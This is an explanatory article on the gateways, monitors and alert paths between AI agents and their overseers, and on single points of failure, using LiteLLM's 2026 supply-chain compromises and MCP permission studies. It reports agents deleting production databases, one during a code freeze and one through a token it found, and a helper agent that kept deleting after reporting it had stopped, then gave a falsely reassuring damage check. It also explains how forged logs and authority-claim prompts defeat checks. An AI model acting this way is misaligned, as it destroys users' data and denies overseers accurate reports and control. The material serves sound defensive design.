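# Intermediary components and single points of failure in AI oversight

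## The components between an AI system and the people who oversee it

Overseeing an AI system means seeing what it does, comparing that with what people want from it, and stopping it when the two differ. With a chatbot, a person can do much of this by reading the answers. An AI agent is harder to oversee. In an agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running commands, editing files, or calling other companies' services, and ordinary software carries them out. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a day. The people responsible for it rely on other software to show them what it does and to provide the controls for stopping it.

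An intermediary component is any software or service through which overseers see, check or stop what an AI system does. A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone makes a function fail. Reliability engineers have long looked for such parts in bridges, power supplies and server clusters. In AI oversight, a single point of failure is any component whose failure alone leaves people unable to see or stop what the AI system does.

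### One action, from request to alert

Suppose a programmer at a small software company asks a coding agent to clear leftover test data out of a database. The agent mistakes the table of customers' orders for test data and proposes to delete it.

The agent software bundles the programmer's request with standing instructions and some files, then sends the bundle to a model gateway, a service that routes requests between applications and AI models. The gateway usually holds the keys that model providers require, the filters that screen requests and replies, and the logs of both. Here it adds the company's key, records the request and forwards it to the model. The reply returns by the same route and contains a short piece of structured text that names a tool (the database client) and a command for it (delete the orders table). The model has only produced text, so the database doesn't change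 unless another program runs the command.

The agent software sends the command to a tool gateway, a service between an AI agent and its tools that can allow, change, hold or refuse each action. The gateway might change the deletion to a renaming, which the programmer could undo, or hold the command until a person approves it. It selects a response using prewritten rules or a judge model, which is a language model used to rate or rule on another system's output or action.

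*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) proposes a design for this step, so far without measured results. Its checkpoint checks whether the agent has permission for this kind of action, whether the action satisfies the policies attached to that permission, and whether it would leave the system in a state that breaks a general rule. The example agent needs permission to delete tables because its job is to clear test data, so deleting the orders table passes the permission check. The deletion fails the last check only if someone has written a rule that the orders table must always exist. Otherwise, the gateway forwards the command, as it was designed to do.

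Meanwhile, a copy of the request, the model's reasoning and the command goes to a monitor, a program or model that reads an AI system's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags what looks wrong. A flag has no effect until it reaches a person who can act on it. The alert path is everything between the flag and that person, including the threshold above which a flag becomes an alert, the service that sends the message, the rota that determines whose phone rings, and the phone itself. An engineer then reads the message, opens the session and presses stop. The stop command needs its own working route back to the agent.

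Many companies also run their agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts programs' access to other machines. The command then reaches the database through a sandbox exit, a network route that the operators allow the sandbox to use. A simple exit allows or blocks traffic by its destination, so if it allows harmless queries to a database, it also allows deletions.

Real events have come close to this example. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database on April 24, 2026, with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for rental businesses. The OECD incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

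### In the path and beside it

Nine seconds is too short for an engineer to read an alert, let alone act on it, so whether a component could have helped PocketOS depends on where it sat. InformIT's *Introduction to Network-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* describes the established distinction in network security between inline and passive sensors. Traffic must pass through an inline sensor, which can therefore block an attack, while a passive sensor receives only a copy of the traffic. The components around the coding agent can also be classed as inline or passive.

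| Component | Position | Power over the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | In the path of requests and replies | Can withhold the request or the reply, before any command reaches a tool |
| Tool gateway | In the path of actions | Can refuse, hold or change the command |
| Sandbox exit | In the path of network traffic | Can block the connection to the database |
| Monitor | Beside the path | Can only report, unless engineers connect it to a pause control |
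| Alert path | Beside the path | Can only deliver the report to a person |

A judge model's position in an oversight system depends on which component consults it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one in the path between an agent and its actions. In auto mode, every tool call by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, goes through a classifier that looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person to approve each action.

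*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built for an internal model that works alone for long periods. The monitor reads the whole run, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to an outcome nobody would approve. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and decides whether work continues. This lets the monitor stop later actions even though it doesn't approve each one beforehand. For example, a pause may prevent the model from deleting an orders table if the steps leading up to the deletion look suspicious, but not if the deletion is the first bad step and the monitor reads it only after it has run.

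A component also affects only the actions that pass through it. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the PocketOS deletion, by Abdelwahab, describes an example. A customer who deleted a storage volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request through the company's programming interface took effect at once. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that opened the whole account and used it through the programming interface, so the 48-hour delay did not apply. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the delay to the programming interface.

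Users also open such routes. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. Auto mode does not apply the broad rules because they would let commands bypass the classifier. In the running example, the tool gateway protects the orders table only while the agent has no other way to reach the database, such as a password in a configuration file.

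An instruction to the agent is not a component in the path. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, during what its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had designated a "code and action freeze". Whatever form the freeze took, it did not block the command.

### Losing the service and losing oversight

Whether a component is a single point of failure depends on the function, since its failure can stop one function without harming another. Two functions matter here: the service, which is the work the agent does for the company, and oversight, which is people's ability to see and stop that work.

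If the model gateway stops, the agent gets no more replies and proposes no more actions, so the company loses the service and programmers complain within minutes. Little oversight is lost, since there is soon nothing new to oversee, although a command already on its way to the database may still run. If the monitor stops, the agent goes on clearing test data and everyone gets their work done, so nobody has a reason to complain, even though part of the oversight is gone, perhaps all of it. A stopped tool gateway can produce either result, depending on whether engineers built the system to fail closed (refuse actions when a check is unavailable) or fail open (let them go ahead unchecked).

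Ordinary availability figures are a poor measure of oversight. A company could truthfully report that its agent was up 99.9% of the time in a month when the monitor was off the whole time.

Whether a part of the example is a single point of failure for oversight depends on what else could catch the deletion. If the tool gateway has no rule about the orders table, the monitor, every link of the alert path, the engineer on duty and the stop control are all single points of failure, because losing any one of them lets the deletion through. If the gateway also has a judge model that blocks such deletions, none of them is a single point of failure, as long as the judge model shares no part with them.

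### How a component fails

A component can stop because a process crashes, a key expires or a disk fills up. This can be hard to notice, because a stopped monitor sends no alerts, just like a working monitor with nothing to report. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a draft from the US standards institute, advises administrators to monitor the monitoring components themselves and to verify periodically that they still process events and raise alerts. For the coding agent, engineers could occasionally send the deletion of a dummy table through the system and check whether the phone rings.

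A component can also return a wrong answer while appearing to work normally. Anthropic measured how often this happened with its classifier and with people. It had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions, and in each session it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and let the other 116 through. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than they would have been with their own projects. Even so, the fall within sessions suggests that a person who approves commands all day becomes a weaker check as the day goes on.

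Stop controls can fail in the same way. In October 2026 a Windows user described one such case on GitHub, which the Russian trade outlet CNews relayed in *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026). The account rests on the user's word. A helper agent that Claude Code had launched to remove temporary files ran a faulty command and began deleting the user's personal files and projects. The user tried to stop it and was told that the task had stopped successfully, but the deletion continued. It lasted about 50 minutes in all and erased 116 gigabytes. Claude Code then checked for damage by testing whether the main folders still existed, and gave a reassuring answer because they did, although they were empty. Only inspecting the disk would have shown that both answers were wrong.

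Finally, an outside attacker, an employee, or conceivably the agent itself can take over a component. This is the worst case, because the component keeps running, but its new controller can choose when it stops and when it gives a wrong answer. Whoever takes over a gateway also gets whatever it holds. In the example, they could use the tool gateway's database password to delete the orders table directly, without involving the agent, and then edit the log. NIST's draft recommends separate accounts for each administrator, restricted network access to the monitoring components, and logs in both local and central storage. If an intruder alters only one copy of a log, someone can find the mismatch.

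### Parts in series and in parallel

Parts are in series when a function needs all of them, and in parallel when any one of them is enough. Suppose again that the tool gateway has no rule about the orders table, so that everything depends on the monitor and what follows it. Some invented figures show the arithmetic. The copy of the command reaches the monitor 99% of the time. The monitor flags the deletion in 90% of the cases that reach it, the alert arrives for 95% of flags, and the engineer stops the agent in time after 80% of alerts. The chance that the whole chain works is the product:

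0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.68

About one in three such deletions goes through, even though no part fails more than one time in five. A perfect monitor would raise the share stopped to only about 75%, because the other three parts would still fail as often as before.

Now add a judge model at the tool gateway that blocks 90% of such deletions before they run. The gateway and the monitoring chain are in parallel, since either can save the table. A deletion succeeds only if the gateway misses it, with a chance of 0.10, and the chain fails as well, with a chance of 0.32:

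0.10 × 0.32 ≈ 0.03

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful actions that every check in a stack lets through. Combining two mediocre checks seems to make this rate low.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Otherwise, the gateway's miss rate must be multiplied by the chain's miss rate among the deletions that the gateway missed, whereas 0.32 is the chain's miss rate over all deletions. The two rates may differ a good deal, because a deletion that resembles routine cleaning is likely to get past both checks for the same reason. If the chain missed 80% of the deletions that the gateway missed, the joint miss rate would be 0.08. If it missed all of them, the rate would be 0.10, and the monitor, the alert path and the engineer would have added nothing. Anthropic's experiment gives some evidence of dependence. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that got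 past the classifier, about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall.

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job, so the job still gets done if one fails. Diversity means that those components differ in design, supplier or the information they use, so they are less likely to share a flaw. A common-cause failure is one event or shared flaw that makes several components fail together. Suppose the judge model at the tool gateway and the monitor both use the same account with a model provider, while the agent uses a separate account. If the key to the shared account expires, both checks stop while the agent keeps running. If the gateway fails open, meaning it allows tool calls when its judge is unavailable, that key is a single point of failure for oversight, even though a system diagram would show two checks in parallel.

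## Model gateways and the keys, logs and filters they hold

A company that sends all its AI traffic through one model gateway keeps its keys, filters and logs in one place, which helps its overseers but also makes the gateway worth attacking. One example is LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway that provides a single interface to more than 100 language models. The company behind it, also called LiteLLM, publishes reports on its own failures, and in 2026 it twice reported that attackers had put malicious code into its official releases.

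### A request through the gateway

When the coding agent from the earlier example sends its request, the gateway first checks which application or agent sent it. It gives each one its own virtual key, which works only at the gateway. GitGuardian's *LiteLLM API Key* explains that each virtual key in LiteLLM has a budget, a rate limit and a list of permitted models. Separate keys let an overseer see which agent sent a request and cut off that agent alone by deleting its key. An administrator deletes keys by logging in with the master key, which gives anyone who has it control of the whole gateway. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet, in which nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or asked for no key at all.

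Authentication can also fail by misidentifying the caller. In April, LiteLLM (2026) disclosed a flaw that let one caller pass as another when administrators had switched on an optional login method. The gateway would then log requests under the wrong agent, and an overseer who acted on that log would cut off an agent that hadn't made them.

Next, the gateway chooses a model. LiteLLM's *v1.84.0* describes how administrators can give each group of models its own rule, such as picking the copy that answers fastest. An overseer can use a single list of permitted models to withdraw a model from every application at once, although a provider may serve a different version from the one the gateway requests. The list can also become outdated. According to LiteLLM, on February 23, 2026, gateways with a certain kind of access rule rejected every request to a newly added Anthropic model for about three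 hours because part of the software had not refreshed its model names. Users could easily notice that error because their requests failed, but an outdated list that still permitted a withdrawn model would prompt no complaints because requests would still succeed.

The gateway then swaps the virtual key for the provider's key. The agent never holds the provider's key, so it cannot use that key to bypass the gateway, and the company can replace the key without changing any application. But the gateway needs a usable copy of every provider's key, so an intruder who controls the gateway can take them all.

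An input filter screens each request, for example by removing customers' names or refusing to send source code outside the company. It covers every application, including those whose programmers never considered these risks. But the filter has to read everything, including secrets. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that when a company's custom filter returned the full request, the gateway could copy callers' keys into its logs in readable form, exposing them to anyone with access to the spending logs or the connected monitoring system. Requests went through as usual, and LiteLLM listed the duration as unknown. Shriki found a worse flaw that let a logged-in user take full control of the gateway's machine through the custom filter feature.

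The gateway then translates the request into the provider's format and makes the call. Overseers can inspect traffic to different providers in one form, but the model receives the gateway's version of the request, which may differ from what the application sent. Between July 4 and July 10, 2026, two LiteLLM versions moved some instructions to a different place in requests from Claude Code to Amazon's Bedrock service. The answers stayed correct, so the problem showed up only in the bill and the reuse statistics. The provider could reuse much less of its earlier work, and daily spending doubled or tripled for the teams that reported the problem.

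An output filter checks the reply before it reaches the agent software. In the example, it could withhold the command to delete the orders table, if it runs. A changelog reproduced by NewReleases includes a fix for LiteLLM filters attached to particular models. These filters had not been running on replies that arrive all at once instead of word by word. A filter that doesn't run is as hard to notice as a stopped monitor, because every reply still arrives.

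The gateway then logs the caller, the model, the text and the cost. With one log for all applications, an investigator can trace an agent's requests over a whole day. But if an entry is missing or false, everyone who relies on the log is misled in the same way. Small faults can cause such errors without being noticed. On January 27, 2026, a malformed entry in LiteLLM's price list made some gateways fall back on an old copy. For about 20 minutes, those gateways lost track of spending on newer models, while all requests still went through.

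Finally, the gateway passes the reply to the agent software. An overseer can halt every agent in the company by withholding replies at this step. Anyone who takes over the gateway can also change the reply, which contains the agent's next command, and the agent software would normally treat the altered command as the model's own. LiteLLM offers a tool gateway under the same controls as its model gateway, so a company that uses both runs two of its oversight components in one piece of software.

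### The March 2026 compromise

At 10:39 UTC on March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, to PyPI, the public library of Python packages, and soon afterwards they uploaded another, 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined both after about 40 minutes, but it warns everyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM up to 16:00 UTC. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains the later time by reporting that the company and PyPI had deleted the packages by then. The packages were therefore open to download for about 40 minutes, and the longer window looks like a precaution.

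ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports more than 95 million downloads a month across all versions of the package. At an even rate, that is about 88,000 in 40 minutes. This is a rough upper limit on downloads of the malicious versions, because many of the 88,000 would have been older versions.

The malicious code searched each machine for passwords and keys to cloud accounts, databases and other servers. It also tried to fetch secrets from AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's separate store for keys, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026). The code in version 1.82.8 could run whenever Python started, even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

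The attackers probably reached the release process through a security scanner. LiteLLM's build pipeline, the automated chain that tests, packages and publishes each version, ran a scanner called Trivy. Attackers had compromised Trivy five days earlier, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, name three weaknesses that let a bad scanner lead to a bad release:

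- Every stage of the pipeline ran in one shared environment.
- That environment contained long-lived keys for publishing releases.
- The pipeline did not hold Trivy to a fixed, known version.

The publishing keys let the attackers upload packages directly to PyPI without running the pipeline or changing the project's source code on GitHub.

A bug in the malware led to its discovery by making it start copies of itself until machines ran out of memory. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reports that Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch found the tampered versions after the package crashed inside the code editor Cursor. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* attributes the discovery to luck, because the attackers might have gone on collecting keys unnoticed if their code had been better.

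The quarantine stopped the downloads, but the attackers still had the data they had stolen. The cloud security firm Wiz saw them exploring victims' cloud accounts, in some cases within 24 hours of the theft, according to Assured Intelligence (2026). In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said in 24 Канал's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026) that some of the keys still worked almost five months after the theft, although affected organisations had announced that they had replaced them all.

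### The October 2026 compromise

A malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.107.0, was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on October 21, 2026, according to Help Net Security. LiteLLM's container images, which bundle the gateway with the software it needs, carried the same code from 11:46 to 14:20. The Vanguard USA reports that Wiz puts the PyPI quarantine at 13:20 and the number of downloads at about 49,000. The number of users is probably lower, because automated build machines download the same package repeatedly.

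The download figure gives a rough idea of how many installations took the newest version without anyone choosing it. LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week, or some 237,000 in those 104 minutes at an even rate, so about one in five would have been the malicious version.

The March incident did not affect users of the official container image, because LiteLLM built that image with pinned versions of its components. In October, the official image was malicious. Neither incident affected customers who used the company's private enterprise registry.

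The October code searched for much the same credentials as before, plus the login files of coding agents such as Codex and Claude. It also tried to read providers' keys from the gateway's database, though the security firm Socket cautions, according to Help Net Security, that this doesn't prove the attackers got the keys from any particular gateway. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours the attackers were testing which of Amazon's AI models they could reach with stolen accounts.

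LiteLLM gave two explanations of how the attacker got in. On the day of the attack, it suspected that the attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw in an internal gateway and then taken engineers' access tokens from the gateway's logs. News reports repeated this version. On October 23 the company marked parts of it as inaccurate or incomplete and named a new analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), as the authoritative record. The new analysis traces the attack to a key that LiteLLM had published by mistake.

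The Vanguard USA reports that on May 27, a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental platform where LiteLLM ran AI agents went into a public code repository. The team noticed and flagged the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. It still worked 136 days later, on October 10, when the attacker used it to enter the platform.

There the attacker found the GitHub token that the platform used to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full rights over all its repositories, far more than the platform needed to propose changes. The attacker used those rights to obtain two engineers' tokens, then used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

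### Why the hardening after March did not hold

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It separated the stages of the pipeline, moved towards short-lived publishing keys and began signing its images. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases went through a private repository, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish them. LiteLLM's *April Townhall Updates* (2026) listed "reducing reliance on any single credential or release path" among its aims.

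Most of these measures were a response to the March attack, in which attackers stole publishing keys and bypassed the pipeline. In October the attacker used the pipeline itself, which built, signed and published the malicious version like any other. A valid signature proves that a file came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but not that the right people started the pipeline or gave it the right code.

The laptop rule guarded against this because it required a physical object that a thief could not copy over the internet, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that same week. The team wanted two engineers to be able to send customers bug fixes every day, so it temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release. GitHub accepts a token no matter who presents it, and the attacker could use the rights of one stolen owner token to get both engineers' tokens. A single theft supplied both approvals,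 which makes this a common-cause failure.

If the rule had still been in force, this release would probably have failed, or the attacker would have needed another step that someone might have noticed. The rule might not have kept the attacker out for good, since a person with an owner's rights can often change the rules. IT-Administrator, working from LiteLLM's first account, reports that the attacker switched off one protection in this way. LiteLLM wrote in that account that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". According to the later analysis, all the access came from one unrevoked key, which makes "independent" hard to defend.

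### Stolen keys and false logs

If the gateway goes down, the agents stop too, so little oversight is lost. A thief who steals a provider's key, however, can call the provider directly while everything keeps running, bypassing the company's filters and log. Those calls show up only in the provider's own records and on the bill. An AI agent that came across such a key could do the same, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it found on its user's machine.

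A stolen master key is worse, because its holder can change what overseers rely on, such as the filters, the permitted models and the list of users. Help Net Security reports that in October LiteLLM found an unexpected user account with an unremarkable name on its internal gateway. An administrator scanning a long list of users could easily mistake such an account for a colleague's.

A false log can hide an attack from monitors and mislead the people who investigate it later. Suppose an intruder controls the gateway in the running example and changes a harmless reply into a command to delete the orders table, then logs the harmless reply. A monitor that reads the gateway's log raises no flag. Investigators see that the table is gone but find only the harmless reply in the log, so they may spend a week looking for a fault in the agent software. If the entry were missing instead, they would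 at least know that the log was incomplete.

According to LiteLLM's first account, the October attacker used a third engineer's GitHub account to delete the records of the release jobs, which left investigators with fewer logs. That may be partly why the company's first explanation was wrong.

The attackers designed both malicious versions mainly to steal credentials, and there is no public sign that they rewrote any customer's filters or logs. The October version could have been used for that, because one part of it kept checking a file on GitHub for the address of further code to download and run. The file was empty when Socket's researchers looked on October 21.

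### Where each remedy moves the dependency

One remedy is to keep the providers' keys in a separate vault and have the gateway fetch each key when it needs it. A thief who copies the gateway's configuration then gets no provider keys, and the vault can record every fetch. But the vault must grant access to the identity under which the gateway runs, and malicious code on the same machine can often use that identity to open the vault. The March malware tried to do this with Amazon's vault.

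Short-lived keys also help because people often fail to finish revoking keys, and a key that expires after an hour stops working without anyone having to revoke it. LiteLLM flagged its master key in May but left it working. According to SOCRadar, a security vendor, the chain of attacks that led through Trivy also began with a credential that its owners had replaced but not fully revoked.

A narrow scope limits what a thief can do with a key before it expires. If the October token had only allowed its holder to propose code changes, it would not have given the attacker control of every repository. Okta's *LiteLLM supply chain attack*, which promotes the company's own product, describes tokens that are also usable only by their original recipient.

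Short-lived keys create a dependency on the service that issues them. If that service stops, every agent soon loses access, and an attacker who takes it over can issue keys at will. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing its releases with a stored key and adopted a method that doesn't need one. Attackers can no longer steal the signing key, but they could still sign a malicious release by hijacking the pipeline.

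Pinning means installing one fixed version until someone changes it. It protects users from a malicious new release but preserves old flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised affected users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release that it had verified. In April, LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in how the gateway checks keys in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so everyone who had stayed on 1.82.6 had the flaw. Attackers began exploiting it within 36 hours of disclosure and needed no key, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*.

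A short waiting period is a reasonable compromise, and Dholakia and Jaff planned one for the packages that LiteLLM depends on. PyPI quarantined both malicious releases within two hours, so a user who waited a day before each upgrade would have avoided both and might still have fixed the April flaw before attacks began. The wait works only if other people install first and notice something wrong, as they did in March because their machines crashed.

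In November, LiteLLM opened a private registry that gives organisations patches for the most severe flaws before the public gets them. LiteLLM says it did this because attackers with AI agents can quickly work out a flaw from its published patch. Organisations that use the registry come to depend on it, and everyone else waits longer for the patches.

Copying a gateway's logs to separate storage, where the gateway can add entries but not change them, protects the entries written before an attacker takes over the gateway. After the takeover, the attacker can make the gateway write the same false entries to its own log and the copy. Each copy is also another place where a thief could find keys that were logged by mistake, so the gateway should remove secrets from log entries before sending them.

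To catch false entries, someone has to compare the log with records that the gateway doesn't write, such as the provider's count of requests. If the provider counted 10,000 requests on a key and the gateway logged 9,000, either the log is incomplete or somebody is using the key elsewhere. This comparison depends on the provider's figures and on software that can also fail. FutureSearch, whose engineer had raised the alarm in March, later ran an older LiteLLM version with a fault that broke its cost records. Its billing program found no cost data, logged this and exited normally. A program that compares logs should raise an alert when data is missing, as well as when the counts differ.

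## Tool gateways and the case for a single checkpoint

An organisation can send all its agents' actions through one tool gateway, just as it can send all its requests through one model gateway. Computer security specialists argued for this kind of checkpoint in the 1970s, when people who did not trust each other began to share computers.

### A tool call without a gateway

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), Anthropic introduced this open standard in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. The protocol defines three roles. The host is the AI application, which in the running example is the coding agent's software. Servers are separate programs that offer tools and run them, such as one that works on the company's database. Clients are connectors inside the host, one for each server.

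When the agent starts work, the client requests a list of tools from the database server. The server returns each tool's name, its description and the format of its arguments. The host gives this list to the model along with the programmer's request to clear out test data. The model outputs a tool name and arguments, in this case the tool that deletes tables and the name of the orders table. The client sends these to the server, which deletes the table using its own database password and reports success. The host passes the result to the model, which chooses its next action.

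No step in this sequence includes a safety check, and the protocol doesn't require the host to run one (Son, 2026, *Governed MCP*). The company can build checks into the host or the server, or put a gateway between them.

### The same call through a gateway

The client treats the gateway as its server, and the database server treats the gateway as a client, so neither needs new code.

When the client requests the list of tools, the gateway identifies the agent and removes every tool the agent has no permission to use. The coding agent might get a tool for running queries but not the one for deleting tables. The model could still name the missing tool, by guessing or because it read the name somewhere else.

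The agent may also be working from an old list of tools. Since the protocol's revision of July 28, 2026, servers must state how long a client may keep a tool list and whether shared intermediaries may store it, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026). If the company withdraws permission for a tool while a stored list is still valid, the tool stays on the agent's list. If someone labels one agent's filtered list as public, a shared cache could give it to another agent.

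The gateway therefore needs to check again when the call arrives. It can then also read the arguments, which don't exist yet when the client asks for the list of tools. In the example, a general database query tool can often delete tables too, so hiding the deletion tool achieves little unless the gateway reads the queries.

Until recently, ordinary network equipment could do little of this. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that web gateways normally route traffic by its headers, while MCP kept the tool's name in the body of the message. MCP's July revision requires the name in a header as well, so a simple filter can now block a tool by name. Most arguments are still in the body, however, and the header may name a different tool from the body. The revision defines an error for such mismatches, but a gateway that reads only headers depends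 on the server to catch them.

A gateway could hold a call for approval by using another part of the revision, which lets a server reply that it needs more input. The client then repeats the call with the programmer's answer. The answer passes through the agent's own software, so this kind of approval is only as reliable as that software.

If the call passes, the gateway forwards it with whatever credentials the database server requires. It then inspects the result before the host receives it, and can remove customers' personal data or instructions that an attacker has planted for the model to follow. Inspecting the result can't undo any damage the call did to the orders table, but it may prevent a later mistake.

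Finally, the gateway logs the caller, the tool, the arguments, its decision and the result. One intended action can produce two log entries, because under the July revision a client that loses its connection before the result arrives must send the call again as a new request with a new number. The server may already have completed the first request. Repeating it does no further harm if the call deletes a table, but a repeated refund pays the customer twice.

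### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried that users with legitimate accounts might attack the system from inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around the concept of a reference monitor, in which every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program must pass a check against a list of what the program's user may do. An AI agent resembles the Air Force's insider in that it has legitimate access and may misuse it, by mistake or because someone has manipulated the agent.

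Anderson requires that the check always run. If a system suspends it for some programs, he argues, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards. If the company exempts a trusted clean-up script from the gateway's rules, anyone who can edit that script can delete the orders table. A gateway that filters the list of tools but lets every call through also fails this requirement.

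The agent must also have no way around the check, which a gateway cannot ensure on its own. A gateway that covered only the PocketOS agent's MCP tools would not have intercepted the agent's direct call to the cloud provider. The company also has to keep passwords away from the agent and block network connections that bypass the gateway.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof. Running the gateway on a separate machine, under an account that no agent can use, does much to protect it. Coding agents pose an extra risk because a company may keep the gateway's rules in a code repository, where an agent with write access could change them. A separate machine also doesn't protect against malicious updates like those LiteLLM's users received.

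Anderson's last requirement is that the mechanism be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that are demonstrably complete. He rejected GCOS III, an operating system of the time, partly because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A tool gateway's permission table can meet this requirement. With 20 roles and 500 tools, there are 10,000 combinations, and a program can test them all. Nobody can test every possible database query, or every input to a judge model with billions of parameters, so testers can only try a sample. Anderson warned that when a team of hired attackers finds no flaw, the system's security is still unknown.

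Even a perfect reference monitor only enforces its list, and the coding agent's job requires a list that permits deleting tables.

### Hiding a tool compared with forbidding it

Instead of using a gateway, a company could try telling the model which tools it may use. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared such instructions with a proxy that checks permissions when tools are listed and again when one is called. The test used 507 tools modelled on services such as Stripe and GitHub, each tagged with a domain such as payments or analytics. Every agent had a signed token containing its role, and a policy file listed the domains each role could use.

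Uppala wrote 200 tasks to try to get an agent to use a tool outside its domain. Some named the forbidden operation and others only implied it. Some claimed special authority. In one of these, a message supposedly from the chief financial officer demanded an urgent refund from an analytics agent. The rest began with a harmless request, then made a forbidden one. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model chose a forbidden tool.

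| Model | All tools visible, no instruction | All tools visible, with a list of permitted ones | Forbidden tools removed by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Claims of authority worked best against Claude Haiku 4.5. In tasks with such claims, the model chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without instructions and 22% of the time with instructions.

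These rates probably overstate the danger of relying on instructions, because Uppala forced the models to choose a tool on every task. In a second experiment, the models were free to decline, and they received 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With instructions alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call on 99% of them, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. The requests differed from those in the first experiment, so these results can't be used to correct its rates. None of the three models is among the strongest current ones. An operator who relies on instructions still has to measure again with every new model, while the proxy's rule stays the same whichever model the company connects.

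The zeros in the last column follow from the design. The model chose from a list that contained only permitted tools, and the second check would have refused any other tool it named. But the test counted only calls to forbidden tools. It would not have counted harmful uses of permitted ones, such as a coding agent with permission to use the database deleting the orders table.

The proxy added little delay. In 1,000 requests on a single machine, it took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to produce the list, and 99% of lists took less than 4.5 milliseconds. A model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to reply. Uppala does not claim that the proxy would be as fast under heavy traffic.

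The proxy also depends on the tags, the policy file and the key that signs the agents' tokens. Uppala excludes attacks on the signing key and the list of tools, and cases where an agent passes its task to a second agent with wider permissions. Companies are likely to encounter this last case even without an attacker, because agents increasingly hand work to other agents. The gateway would check the second agent's permissions and allow the request.

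### Servers that do not distinguish between callers

Anderson's design assumes that the system reliably identifies every user at all times. Many MCP servers don't do this. Suppose the coding agent and a customer-support agent share the database server. A programmer logs in once on behalf of the coding agent, and the server stores that login. When the support agent later calls the same tool, the server reuses the login, and the database runs the command. The database's log lists the server's account for both calls.

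In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They collected 6,137 MCP servers written in Python or JavaScript and built a program that traces each tool call through the code to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or changing a file. The program looks for a check on the caller along the way. If the code doesn't make clear whether there is one, the program runs the tool to find out. It classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure. Some never checked the caller, some checked once and reused the result for everyone, and others checked only certain calls.

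The true share of insecure servers may be somewhat higher. The category breakdown lists only 2,554 servers as secure, so the program seems to have left more than 700 unclassified. Without those, about 53% were insecure. Popular servers did no better. Only 35% of those with more than 1,000 GitHub stars counted as secure, though this group was small. The researchers also examined 87 widely used MCP projects separately and found eight with authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

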